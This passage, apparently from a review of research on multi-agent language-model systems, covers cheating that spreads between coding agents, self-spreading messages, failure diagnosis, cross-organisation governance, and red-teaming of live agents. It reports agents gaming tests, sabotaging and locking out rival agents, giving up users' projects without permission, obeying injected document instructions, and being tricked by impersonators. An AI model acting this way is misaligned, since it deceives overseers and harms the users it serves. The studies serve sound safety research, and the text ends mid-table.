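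Without the totals, two random halves of a population recommended the songs in almost the same proportions. With the totals, the most popular songs varied much more between populations, for every model. When songs appeared in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices always predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal in the no-contact population did.

More capable models followed the crowd less. GPT-5 followed it about as much as people had in a similar experiment in 2006, though those people listened to different songs and chose which to download. Hashemi and colleagues also found that people's choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups, but that the models' choices did not reliably do so.

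It also matters whether wording or opinions spread between agents. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) reports that agents on a simulated social platform came to use similar words, but found no general takeover of their opinions. When the number of hostile posts was the same, posts from four sources did not reliably change honest agents' views more than posts from one source.

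### How cheating spreads between coding agents

In Vaid's study, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures come from live teams, so the agents that saw a cheat may have differed in other ways, such as working on problems where cheating was easier.

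Vaid made a cleaner comparison by planting records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

Approval explains part of the effect. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% after the addition of a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw one of them still cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

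To test how far a cheat could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, but not whether it had passed. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Vaid did not assign neighbours' cheating at random, so some of this gap may have other causes. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest colleagues fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. Cheating also depends heavily on the task. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem given to the networks.

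In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues tested agents running on different models and found that a weaker model's cheating can spread to a much stronger one. They trained small open-weight models in a way that led them to cheat, then showed their code to agents running on 14 models. After seeing ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Code from versions of the small models with only part of the training had almost no effect.

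The ranking of companies is almost the reverse of Vaid's, where the OpenAI models copied cheats and the one Claude model didn't. The studies used different model versions and different kinds of cheat, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another. Even GPT-5.5 was less resistant when it could revise failed work, and with ten examples it cheated in about 25% of the cases in which its first attempt had failed.

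Similar behaviour has appeared without a planted cheater. In a Google DeepMind case study, cheating spread through a shared library, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. In 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Anderson reports that some cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue, although it is unclear how strongly the behaviour spread.

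### When spread dies out

A behaviour can pass between agents and still disappear. Hu and colleagues analyse a chain in which each coder sees k earlier solutions that passed the test. If a small share x of these are cheats, a coder has a chance of about kx of seeing one. Let θ be the chance that it then cheats successfully, and u the chance that it passes the test when it has seen no cheats. The share of cheats among the next set of passing solutions is about kxθ/u, so each step multiplies it by

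R = kθ/u

Cheating grows from a small start if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Suppose each coder sees five solutions, and one cheat among them leads the coder to cheat 10% of the time. If coders who don't cheat pass 40% of the time, R is 1.25 and cheating grows. If they pass 80% of the time, R is 0.63 and cheating dies out, because honest solutions crowd out the cheats. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, cheating died down across the full set of tasks but persisted or grew on several chains of hard tasks.

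In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues found that spread was easier to limit. They studied messages that persuade an agent to adopt a belief or perform an action and then pass the message on. The messages ranged from a love of whales to AI supremacy, and they were refined over many generations to make them spread. In chains of brief meetings between two agents, an agent that had saved a message calling for an action in its core instructions passed it on 55% of the time. At that rate, the message would keep spreading if each such agent met at least two others.

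But harmful messages generally spread less well than harmless ones, and agents with a task often forgot to pass the message on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all the action messages, though GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. On a simulated social network, the researchers' usual method produced no message that spread successfully, and they found no sign that any message had spread very successfully on Moltbook, a real social network for agents.

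Warnings were less effective in Vaid's experiments. When an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, only 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one marked as accepted in the record. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Papadopoulos and colleagues put their warning in the agents' instructions before any contact. The behaviours also differ, since a mind virus has to draw an agent away from its work, while a cheat gives the agent a way to finish it.

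Handing the work to a fresh agent may help more. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, the figure was 32%. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%.

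## Finding the cause of a failure and testing a repair

Vaid needed a control group to discover that some coding agents had cheated because of their instructions, not because they were copying teammates. The record of a failed run can suggest a cause, but it usually takes an experiment to confirm it. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Read the whole record, including what each agent could see when it acted.
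2. Mark the first step after which success became unlikely.
3. Propose a cause for that step.
4. Change only that cause.
5. Rerun the task many times with the change and many times without it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out faults in the scoring and the software environment before blaming an agent. In the clinic scenarios of *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues found that 75 calls to one model's silent teams went unanswered because the testing software had shut down the agents. The callers included at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment in time. Someone who saw only the scores might have blamed poor teamwork.

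An investigator can find the step at which success became unlikely by restarting the run many times from each of several saved points and seeing where the success rate drops. This takes a lot of compute. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses an approximation that takes less, estimating how much each step helped or hurt and picking the worst one.

The final step needs enough reruns to distinguish a real improvement from luck. With about 45 reruns in each group, an investigator has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 45% to 73%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 55%, the investigator would need about 390 reruns in each group.

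### A catalogue of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known catalogue of failures in teams of language models. The latest version covers 1,642 records from seven frameworks (software packages for building teams of agents) and lists 14 types of failure in three categories.

| Category | Share of labels | Types of failure |
|---|---|---|
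| **System design** | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| **Misalignment between agents** | 32.4% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
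| **Checking the work** | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Human experts who labelled the same records agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88, and an AI labeller agreed with humans at a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is 0 when labellers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The percentage of records on which labellers agree can be misleading when a label is rare. If two people each gave a label to a random 10% of records, they would agree on 82% of the records, but their kappa would be 0.

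Shares from an earlier version, based on far fewer records, are still cited. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination, which matches the sum of the first two older shares. In the latest version, that sum is 77%.

Neither figure shows that most failures are coordination failures, because a single agent can also repeat steps or disobey its instructions. Even in the category for misalignment between agents, the most common type of failure is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which doesn't require a second agent. Without that type, the category accounts for only 19% of the labels.

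An INSEAD working paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, sorts the same catalogue of failures differently. It argues that any group with a goal, whether of people or machines, has to solve certain universal problems. Organisation theorists usually include among these problems dividing up the work, assigning it, and getting people the information they need. According to the paper, the failures fit these problems "almost perfectly".

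This is a good reason for engineers to read about organisations, but it is weak evidence that organisations' remedies would work for AI agents. Almost any failure could fit categories this broad, so a good fit is not surprising. The paper leaves open which remedies would work. A stronger test would be to use organisation theory to predict which repair will work, and then try that repair.

### Why a label is not a cause

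Cemri and colleagues found that their labels also occur in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares failed and successful runs for newer models. The most common label in the catalogue is repeating steps. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents did this in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. If half of all runs fail, learning that an agent repeated a step raises the chance that its run failed only from 50% to 55%.

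Wrong checks are more informative. They occurred in 66% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones, so a run with this label is over 80% likely to have failed. But a checker can wrongly approve a final answer only if an earlier mistake has already made it wrong, so this label is bound to be more common in failed runs. Improving the checker may still be the best repair, since correcting either fault might have been enough for the run to succeed.

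The shares may also differ in current systems. Cemri and colleagues' records come from older models such as GPT-4o, and *MAESTRO* (2026) finds that different models fail in different ways. It also finds that AI judges can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given the same information.

Which failures occur also depends on the team's design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that have separate principals and keep their own private records. Three of the catalogue's failure types (repeating steps, losing the history and restarting the conversation) don't arise there, because they depend on the agents sharing one process. These three make up 21% of Cemri and colleagues' labels. Other failures appear instead, such as an agent never discovering that another has a useful ability.

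### Finding the agent and the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking this error in 184 failed runs. Before discussing the difficult cases, they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own answers.

The definition assumes that every step after the correction goes right. Real agents may fail again for another reason, so a rerun gives a better idea of how much a correction would help. Other errors often remain. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a set of 148 records in which people marked 841 errors, or nearly six per record.

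Language models have found this task hard. The best results in Zhang and colleagues' study were 53.5% accuracy in naming the right agent and 14.2% in naming the right step. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that on the same data, DeepSeek-R1, when given the correct answer to the original task, named the right agent in 67% of failures by automatically designed teams and the right step in 31%. For a hand-designed team, which left long records, the figures were 57% and 13%. Current models may well do better.

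Fuller records help investigators find the cause of a failure. The benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) includes what each agent received as well as what it wrote. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that such records improved failure attribution by up to 76.5%.

Another way to get reliable data is to cause failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known. But a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one, especially when the natural failure has several causes.

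Naming the right agent is also of limited use. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may act many times in a run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. Sometimes no agent is at fault. When a group order in *Worse Together* went wrong, an attribution tool would probably name the agent that paid, even if the platform had not yet shown that agent the message about someone's request.

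### Rerunning failed group orders

Paliskara and colleagues tested whether these late messages caused the failures. They reran 142 failed group orders and bookings by Opus 5 teams and 186 by Sonnet 5 teams, with and without repairs. The table shows how often the reruns met the request that the original run had not met.

| What changed | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5% | 30.3% |
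| Only a designated lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The platform blocks the order until the agent placing it has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same block, plus notes on each person's items and a confirmation from each person's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The lead made no clear difference to Opus 5's failed runs, but without the unchanged reruns it would seem to have fixed nearly half of them. Opus 5's teams had honoured the request in 44% of all their original runs, so the failed runs did about as well on a second attempt as an average run did on its first. The mix of scenarios differed, but luck seems to have decided many individual runs.

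Blocking the order raised the rescue rate by 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. That is about half of the failures that unchanged reruns would not have rescued. The lead didn't help because a lead can also place an order without reading its messages.

The researchers also estimated how much of the block's effect came from the agent having seen the request by the time it placed the order. After they allowed for this, 10 points of the gain for Opus 5 and 17 for Sonnet 5 remained in the more cautious of two analyses. Seeing the request in time therefore seems to explain much of the gain, but not all of it. This is only an association, because the block itself affects what the agent has seen.

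The rescue rates leave out reruns that never ended in an order, which could make a repair look better than it is if it stops some teams from ordering. But so few reruns were left out that the block would still have the higher rate even if every one counted as a failure for the block and a success for the unchanged system.

Written rules were less reliable than the block. In separate new runs, the researchers gave agents house rules, such as consulting everybody before ordering and not changing another person's items without permission. The success rate rose by 14 percentage points, to 58%, for Opus 5 and by 24 points, to 61%, for Sonnet 5. Both rates were still well below the coordinators' rates. Agents also kept breaking the rules. More than 90% of the harmful changes to other people's items came before any message from the owner's agent.

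### Instructions at the clinic

Instructions worked much better at the clinic, where many agents had avoided moving routine appointments to fit in urgent patients. When Opus 5's agents failed a patient, they usually gave the patient an appointment on a later day. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered an alternative, such as the waiting list or advice on self-care.

The best set of instructions told agents to offer nothing else until they had checked today's booked appointments for one they could move, to act on news about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5.

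These instructions worked because they addressed each model's mistakes. All three sets the researchers tried included the rule about checking today's appointments, and all three worked about equally well for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 reached 91.8% with a set that also told agents to act on news from other callers, compared with 82.9% for a similar set without that instruction. This fits the earlier diagnosis. When Sonnet 5's teams failed a patient whose facts were scattered across calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in only 47% of cases, compared with 80% for Opus 5.

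The instructed teams also beat the coordinators, which scored 84.3% and 74.2%. But the coordinators didn't get the new instructions, which might have improved their scores too. The result therefore shows that a team can do very well at this clinic, but it doesn't show that a team is better than a single agent.

There could also be harm that the score misses. It counts urgent patients and the people whose appointments they took, but it would not show whether agents had become so quick to book that they also moved routine appointments for callers who could have waited.

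### When a lead helps

A lead agent made little difference to the group orders, but it helped a lot when researchers' agents shared a computing budget. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead with no jobs of its own to direct the other agents. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version beat the team without a lead at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best possible value.

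The likely reason is that nobody had taken responsibility for the whole budget. The lead had instructions to decide within 15 minutes and to put the budget where it would do the most good. With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams with a lead beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users, but not when there were sixteen.

Again, the coordinator had vaguer instructions. Provider errors also removed many runs, including 121 of the 200 four-user runs by Sonnet 5 in one of the best versions. The advantage over the coordinator is therefore less certain than the advantage over a team without a lead.

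The software release shows more clearly what a lead contributes. In the hardest of its three scenarios, four changes together need 130 minutes on one test machine, but the release is in 105 minutes. The best plan is to drop the least important change and finish the other three. The table shows how much of the best possible value each arrangement delivered.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
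| Team without a repair | 65% | 55% |
| A lead without written guidance | 38% | 44% |
| A written charter on setting priorities, no lead | 81% | 58% |
| Agents know the release manager's order of priority, no lead | 97% | 67% |
| Agents know the order and that the last change is out, no lead | 83% | 95% |
| Lead and agents know the order | 45% | 67% |
| Lead and agents know the order, and the lead drops the last change | 95% | 96% |
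| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |

Adding a lead without guidance made things worse. The repairs that worked best told agents which changes mattered most and, for Sonnet 5, also that one change had to be dropped. The second instruction is useful because testing a change that can't make the release takes time from one that can. A lead that doesn't drop any changes may only add discussion when time is limited.

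The four arrangements that mention the release manager's order had only four or five runs each, so small differences between them mean little. Adding a lead to Opus 5 agents that knew the order lowered the result in one of the two easier scenarios and raised it in the other. The coordinator had to work out the priorities itself, so some of the repaired teams' advantage over it may come from better information.

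A lead is therefore most useful when the group has not made a decision and the lead has a good basis for making one. This may also be why appointing a chief executive made little difference when Anthropic's agents built a game.

### Who is able to make the repair

Each of these repairs requires someone to have a particular kind of control. Only the operator of an ordering platform can make it refuse an order, but that block then applies to every agent, regardless of who made the agent or what instructions it has. The clinic's instructions work only if they reach every agent, which is easy when one employer runs them all, and if the agents follow them.

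A lead needs less technical control, since advice alone was enough on the computing budget. But the users had told their agents to accept the lead's decisions, even if some jobs got nothing. The software team needed a release manager with the authority to set everyone's priorities. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces may have neither a lead nor common guidance.

Someone who controls only one agent can't make any of these repairs for the whole group. They can tell their own agent to read its messages before it pays, but this helps only when that agent places the order.

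### A worked diagnosis

Suppose four agents are moving a shop's orders to a new database. The first agent announces that it will copy the old database at noon and that everyone should use the new one from then on. The next morning, some orders are missing. A labeller using Cemri and colleagues' catalogue might label the failure "not asking for clarification". An attribution tool might attribute the failure to the third agent, which kept saving orders to the old database after the copy.

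The record shows that the third agent had read the announcement, so blocking its work until it read its messages would not have helped. The announcement gave no time zone. The first agent meant noon in London, and the third waited until noon in New York, five hours later. The second agent had asked privately which time zone was meant and received the right answer, which the third never saw.

The investigator restarts the run 20 times from each of three saved points. Twelve restarts succeed from just before the announcement, 5 from just after it, and only 1 from just after the first misplaced order. The misplaced order is the first visible symptom, but success had already become unlikely by the time the announcement was made. *TelemetrySuffBench* also distinguishes the origin of a fault from its later signs.

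The failure now has two possible causes, the missing time zone and the private answer. The investigator tests the first by changing the message system so that it adds the time zone whenever an agent mentions a time. Everything else stays the same, including the private channel, because changing both at once might fix the problem without showing which change mattered.

The investigator reruns the task from the start, and 24 of 40 unchanged runs succeed, compared with 36 of 40 runs with the time zone added. The improvement is 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 12 to 48), so the missing time zone was very probably a cause. The investigator next reads the records of the four changed runs that still failed.

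## Agents that answer to different organisations

The investigator in the database example could read every agent's records, change the message system and rerun the job. If the four agents had belonged to four companies, the investigator would have needed permission from each company. The one whose agent kept using the old database might well have refused, because its records showed the misplaced orders.

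When agents answer to different organisations, no one can order them all to stop. Each organisation has information it wants to keep from the others, such as the highest price it would pay. An agent may not know whom it is dealing with. Each organisation also keeps its own logs, which may not match the others'. If several organisations' agents contribute to a loss, it can be unclear who has to pay for it.

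### Three tiers of governance

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for systems whose agents answer to different organisations. Researchers at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the report for the Australian government. The framework sorts systems by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

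| Tier | Who sets the rules | Why one agent might trust another | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Singular** | One organisation governs every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from | A company's own coding agents |
| **Federated** | Several organisations accept shared rules, which they or a platform set | The shared rules bind both sides | Sellers' agents in an online marketplace |
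| **Open** | Nobody governs the whole environment | It has verified the other agent's claims, or it has no reason to | An agent that shops on the open web |

An "organisation" here can be a single team or division, if it has its own authority over its agents. A company can also move to a different tier without noticing. If it builds an agent to serve human customers and some customers start sending their own agents instead, the company now shares a system with agents it doesn't govern.

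Within each tier, Reid and colleagues examine four practices. Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents and principals that caused it. Authorisation means making sure each agent has its principal's permission for what it does. Oversight means people can follow what the agents are doing and step in. Evaluation means testing whether the whole system is fit for its purpose. Reid and colleagues also identify who can put each safeguard in place.

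### One purchase between two firms

In one of their examples, a company sends an agent to an online marketplace to buy server hardware from suppliers' agents and authorises it to spend up to $20,000. During the negotiation, which takes several days, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's internal system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and it agrees to a price above $10,000. Suppose the price is $14,000.

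The marketplace's rules bind both firms, so this case belongs to the federated tier. The table groups the possible safeguards by who can put them in place.

| | Either firm alone | Only by agreement, or through the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorisation** | Recheck the limit just before committing; require a person's approval above a set price | A cooling-off period before the deal becomes final |
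| **Meaning of the terms** | Tell its own agent to ask about anything unclear | Shared definitions; both agents restate the terms before committing |
| **Attribution** | Log its own agent's actions under a named owner | Identities that the other side can verify; signed records that fit together |
| **Oversight** | Watch its own agent and stop it if necessary | Monitoring of the whole market; shared reports of incidents |
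| **Evaluation** | Test its agent against simulated trading partners | Joint tests with the real partners' agents |
| **Liability** | Cap what its agent can commit it to | A named arbitrator and rules on what counts as evidence |

The buyer could have prevented this mistake alone. Its agent only had to recheck the limit before committing to see that $14,000 was too much. Once the deal is done, the buyer needs other people's help to undo it. The seller's agent could not see the buyer's internal limit and may already have set the hardware aside, so in practice the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have given the manager time to cancel, but sellers might resist one because they would have to hold stock for buyers who could still back out.

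Now suppose the price is fine, but the deal promises "delivery by Friday". The seller's agent takes this to mean that the hardware leaves the warehouse by Friday, while the buyer's agent takes it to mean that the hardware arrives by then. A standard order form with a field marked "delivery" would not expose the problem, because each agent would fill it in correctly by its own definition. The firms need a common definition, since neither can fix this by making its own agent more accurate.

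If firms disagree about what their agents said, each has only its own log. Reid and colleagues suggest that each firm sign its records cryptographically. A signature shows that a firm committed itself to a record, but not that the record is true. Matching signed records would be good evidence of what the agents agreed, while conflicting ones would show that at least one is wrong, but not which one.

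Without the marketplace, the firms would be in the open tier and would lose most of the options in the right-hand column. They could voluntarily adopt a common standard, but as in the two-nation example, each firm's best choice may depend on what it expects the other to do. If they don't adopt one, the buyer has to assume that an unknown seller may be hostile and limit what its own agent can do.

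A seller's reputation helps a buyer only if the buyer knows how many separate parties are behind the reviews. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million registered agents. One person with 80 agents could have them all recommend the same seller. But some of the missing infrastructure is starting to appear. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a payment service in Australia that lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase.

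A purchase like this is still slightly ahead of current practice. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected their agents to one another on purpose. Walmart already uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still human. The framework is therefore mainly a guide to who could act. It presents the safeguards as options and does not test how well they would work in such a deal.

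### What privacy costs

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler case in which no agent has authority over the rest. Five agents each manage one person's private calendar of 16 time slots. Together they have to arrange five meetings, each for three of the five people. They can message one another but can't see one another's calendars. Moving an existing appointment carries a penalty, and a program with access to every calendar works out the schedule with the lowest total penalty for comparison.

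The researchers also measured how much calendar information each agent revealed. An observer starts out 50% sure that a given slot in someone else's calendar is occupied. If the slot is occupied and the conversation makes the observer 90% sure of it, the leak for that slot is 0.4. The researchers added up these leaks across slots. After each round, they asked the agents what they believed about the slots. They treat the result as a lower bound because a separate AI judge that read the messages found more leakage.

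The table gives results for the 45 tasks in which some appointments had a higher cost to move than others. Moving one appointment has a cost between 1 and 3, and avoidable cost is the average extra cost to each agent's user in a task.

| Model | Information leaked | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.5 | 77% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.6 | 77% | 1.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.2 | 79% | 0.59 |
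| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1 | 82% | 0.36 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 8.6 | 79% | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.9 | 84% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3 | 84% | 0.38 |

Models that leaked more information generally scheduled more meetings, but the gain was small for the amount leaked. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked more than four times as much as Llama 4 Maverick and scheduled 7 percentage points more of its meetings. The pattern was weaker in the other 45 tasks, where moving any appointment carried the same penalty. It also doesn't prove that sharing more information caused the success, because models differ in other ways, the teams were mixed, and agreeing on a time itself reveals that someone can be free then.

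The models rank in a different order on avoidable cost. Llama 4 Maverick leaked least and also had the lowest avoidable cost. But this measure covers only meetings the agents scheduled, so a model can score well by failing to schedule the difficult ones. Zou and colleagues note that an agent that says little about its user's costs makes it harder for the other agents to share the burden fairly.

Like agents working for different firms, these agents have separate principals and private information, but they all want the meetings to happen. Agents for two firms haggling over a price would have reasons to mislead each other, so they would probably find it harder to share the right information.

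### When the orders are incompatible

The agents' goals did conflict in the experiment where three agents had to translate one program into different languages. The program ran on a single server, and each agent had orders to replace it with a version in its assigned language. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model. With every model, the agents soon took each other's work for deliberate obstruction, and their sabotage grew more aggressive, though they sometimes disguised it.

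Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. Episodes ended in a truce when all three agents agreed on a way to stop, by force when one agent locked the others out, and by withdrawal when all but one gave up. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled.

Some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview ended in a truce only after one agent had locked the others out and then reversed the lockout. Anthropic concludes that these more capable models are not strictly better at resolving conflict, partly because they can also take forceful action faster.

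A truce could also mean abandoning a user's instruction. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up their users' projects. The agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust.

Only one version could run on the server, so any settlement would have disappointed at least two of the three users. More seriously, the agents settled the matter themselves. This may be what Reid and colleagues call a failure of authorisation, since nobody had given the agents permission to concede. In many other truces, the agents explained the clash and asked a human to decide. Anyone scoring such an experiment should count these two kinds of truce separately.

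Each agent had enough control over the server to lock the others out. Separate companies would rarely give each other that much control, though two departments of one company might. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment.

### Failures that begin inside one organisation

A firm that deals with another firm's agents usually sees only the final message or product. Mistakes made inside one firm can therefore reach another without any sign of how they arose. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied how such mistakes arise in five simulated company workflows. They used ten models for each workflow and analysed 1,158 runs in all.

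| Workflow | What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Several service agents compensate the same customer | Each payment was within the agent's own limit, but the total exceeded the company's cap | 47 of 60 runs |
| A powerful vice-president wrongly blames a supplier for an incident | The agent reviewing the incident publicly blamed the supplier too | 20% of runs, against 1.7% when an intern made the same claim |
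| A request for a discount passes through several roles | The final email to the customer misstated whether the company had approved the discount or whether anyone had submitted it for approval | 38 of 150 runs |
| One agent passes a request for information to a specialist agent | Restricted information reached someone with no right to it | 70 of 90 runs |
| The system assigns a contract to a reviewer | It bypassed the reviewer who had the relevant policy evidence | 149 of 240 runs |

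Two of these failures directly affect outsiders. The supplier takes the blame for something it didn't do, and the customer may expect a discount that nobody approved. Ma and colleagues designed the workflows to bring out such failures, so the rates don't show how common the failures are in real companies. Later steps also caught some errors. In the discount workflow, 60 of the 96 errors introduced at a handover never reached the customer.

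The specialist agents could have checked what the person asking was entitled to see, but didn't in any of the 90 runs. Ma and colleagues then changed the system to pass the person's permissions along with the request. In 20 new runs with one model, the agents answered every request without leaking restricted information. With so few runs, this result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

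This repair was possible because one company ran both agents. Similarly, only the operator of the ordering platform could make it block an order. If another firm ran the specialist, the two firms would first have to agree on a way for the specialist to verify the permissions it received.

Shen and colleagues studied whole simulated firms in which every agent had a role and worked towards a common goal. They set 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with ethics. In ten, based on cases in which American regulators had penalised companies, the agents had to write a business proposal. In the other two, they had to write software. One program was to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles tended to be false. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and the cheapest treatment policy missed more cases.

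The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, teams were more effective and less ethical than single agents on all three kinds of task. Single agents refused more proposals, but that explained only about 22% of the ethics gap. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also judged the teams' work less ethical, with an average score of 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

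With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared on two kinds of task, and so did the teams' business advantage. This suggests that the newer teams had become more like single agents, rather than both more effective and more ethical than them. The ethics gap didn't shrink on news recommendations. The OpenAI models in the study showed no consistent gap.

In the consultancy teams, agents that raised ethical objections often got no reply, and their colleagues then left them out of later emails. This is a particular concern for clients of such a firm. The agent writing the proposal was less likely to hear the objections, and a client who read only the proposal would probably never learn of them. Still, each simulated firm had one operator and one goal, so the study shows how a firm made of agents might behave but not how two such firms would treat each other.

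### Strangers in a live system

The study with the most realistic mix of people, *Agents of Chaos* by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, involved no firms. It ran six agents on a live system in February 2026. The agents had memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands on their own machines. Two people owned the agents. Over two weeks, twenty researchers, most of whom had no authority over the agents, talked to them and tried to make them fail.

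One researcher impersonated an agent's owner on Discord by copying the owner's display name. In a channel where the agent had already dealt with the researcher, it detected that the account's permanent ID didn't match the owner's and refused to help. In a new private channel, it accepted the name. The researcher then got it to delete its stored memory and hand over administrative control. Putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions would help on Discord but would not protect an agent that meets people on many platforms.

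Two other agents received an email saying that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They correctly suspected a trick and asked the owner to confirm his identity. But they asked through the Discord account that the email said was compromised, so a real impostor could have passed the check. A firm that receives a suspicious message from a partner's agent should confirm it through a separate channel.

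Problems also spread from one agent to another. A researcher persuaded an agent to follow rules in an online document, then later added harmful instructions to it. The agent followed those instructions about half the time. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked. But when one agent noticed that a researcher was making suspicious requests, it warned a second agent, which promised to be more careful. The researchers found no lasting record of that promise in the second agent's memory.

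Liability was unclear even in this small group. One agent disabled its owner's email program to protect a secret for someone else, but the secret could still be recovered. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of the agent software or the company that trained the model.

The study consists of individual cases, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often. The agents had more freedom than a careful company would allow, and the software's developers advise against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. The two owners belonged to the same research project and had no contract or commercial rivalry between them.

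### Which claims researchers have tested on separate organisations

Some evidence comes from real competing firms, but it concerns older software. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms that had no explicit way to communicate. Reid and colleagues also describe a 2025 trial in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

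For agents based on language models, the studies described here stop short of separate organisations.

| Claim | Where researchers have tested it | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
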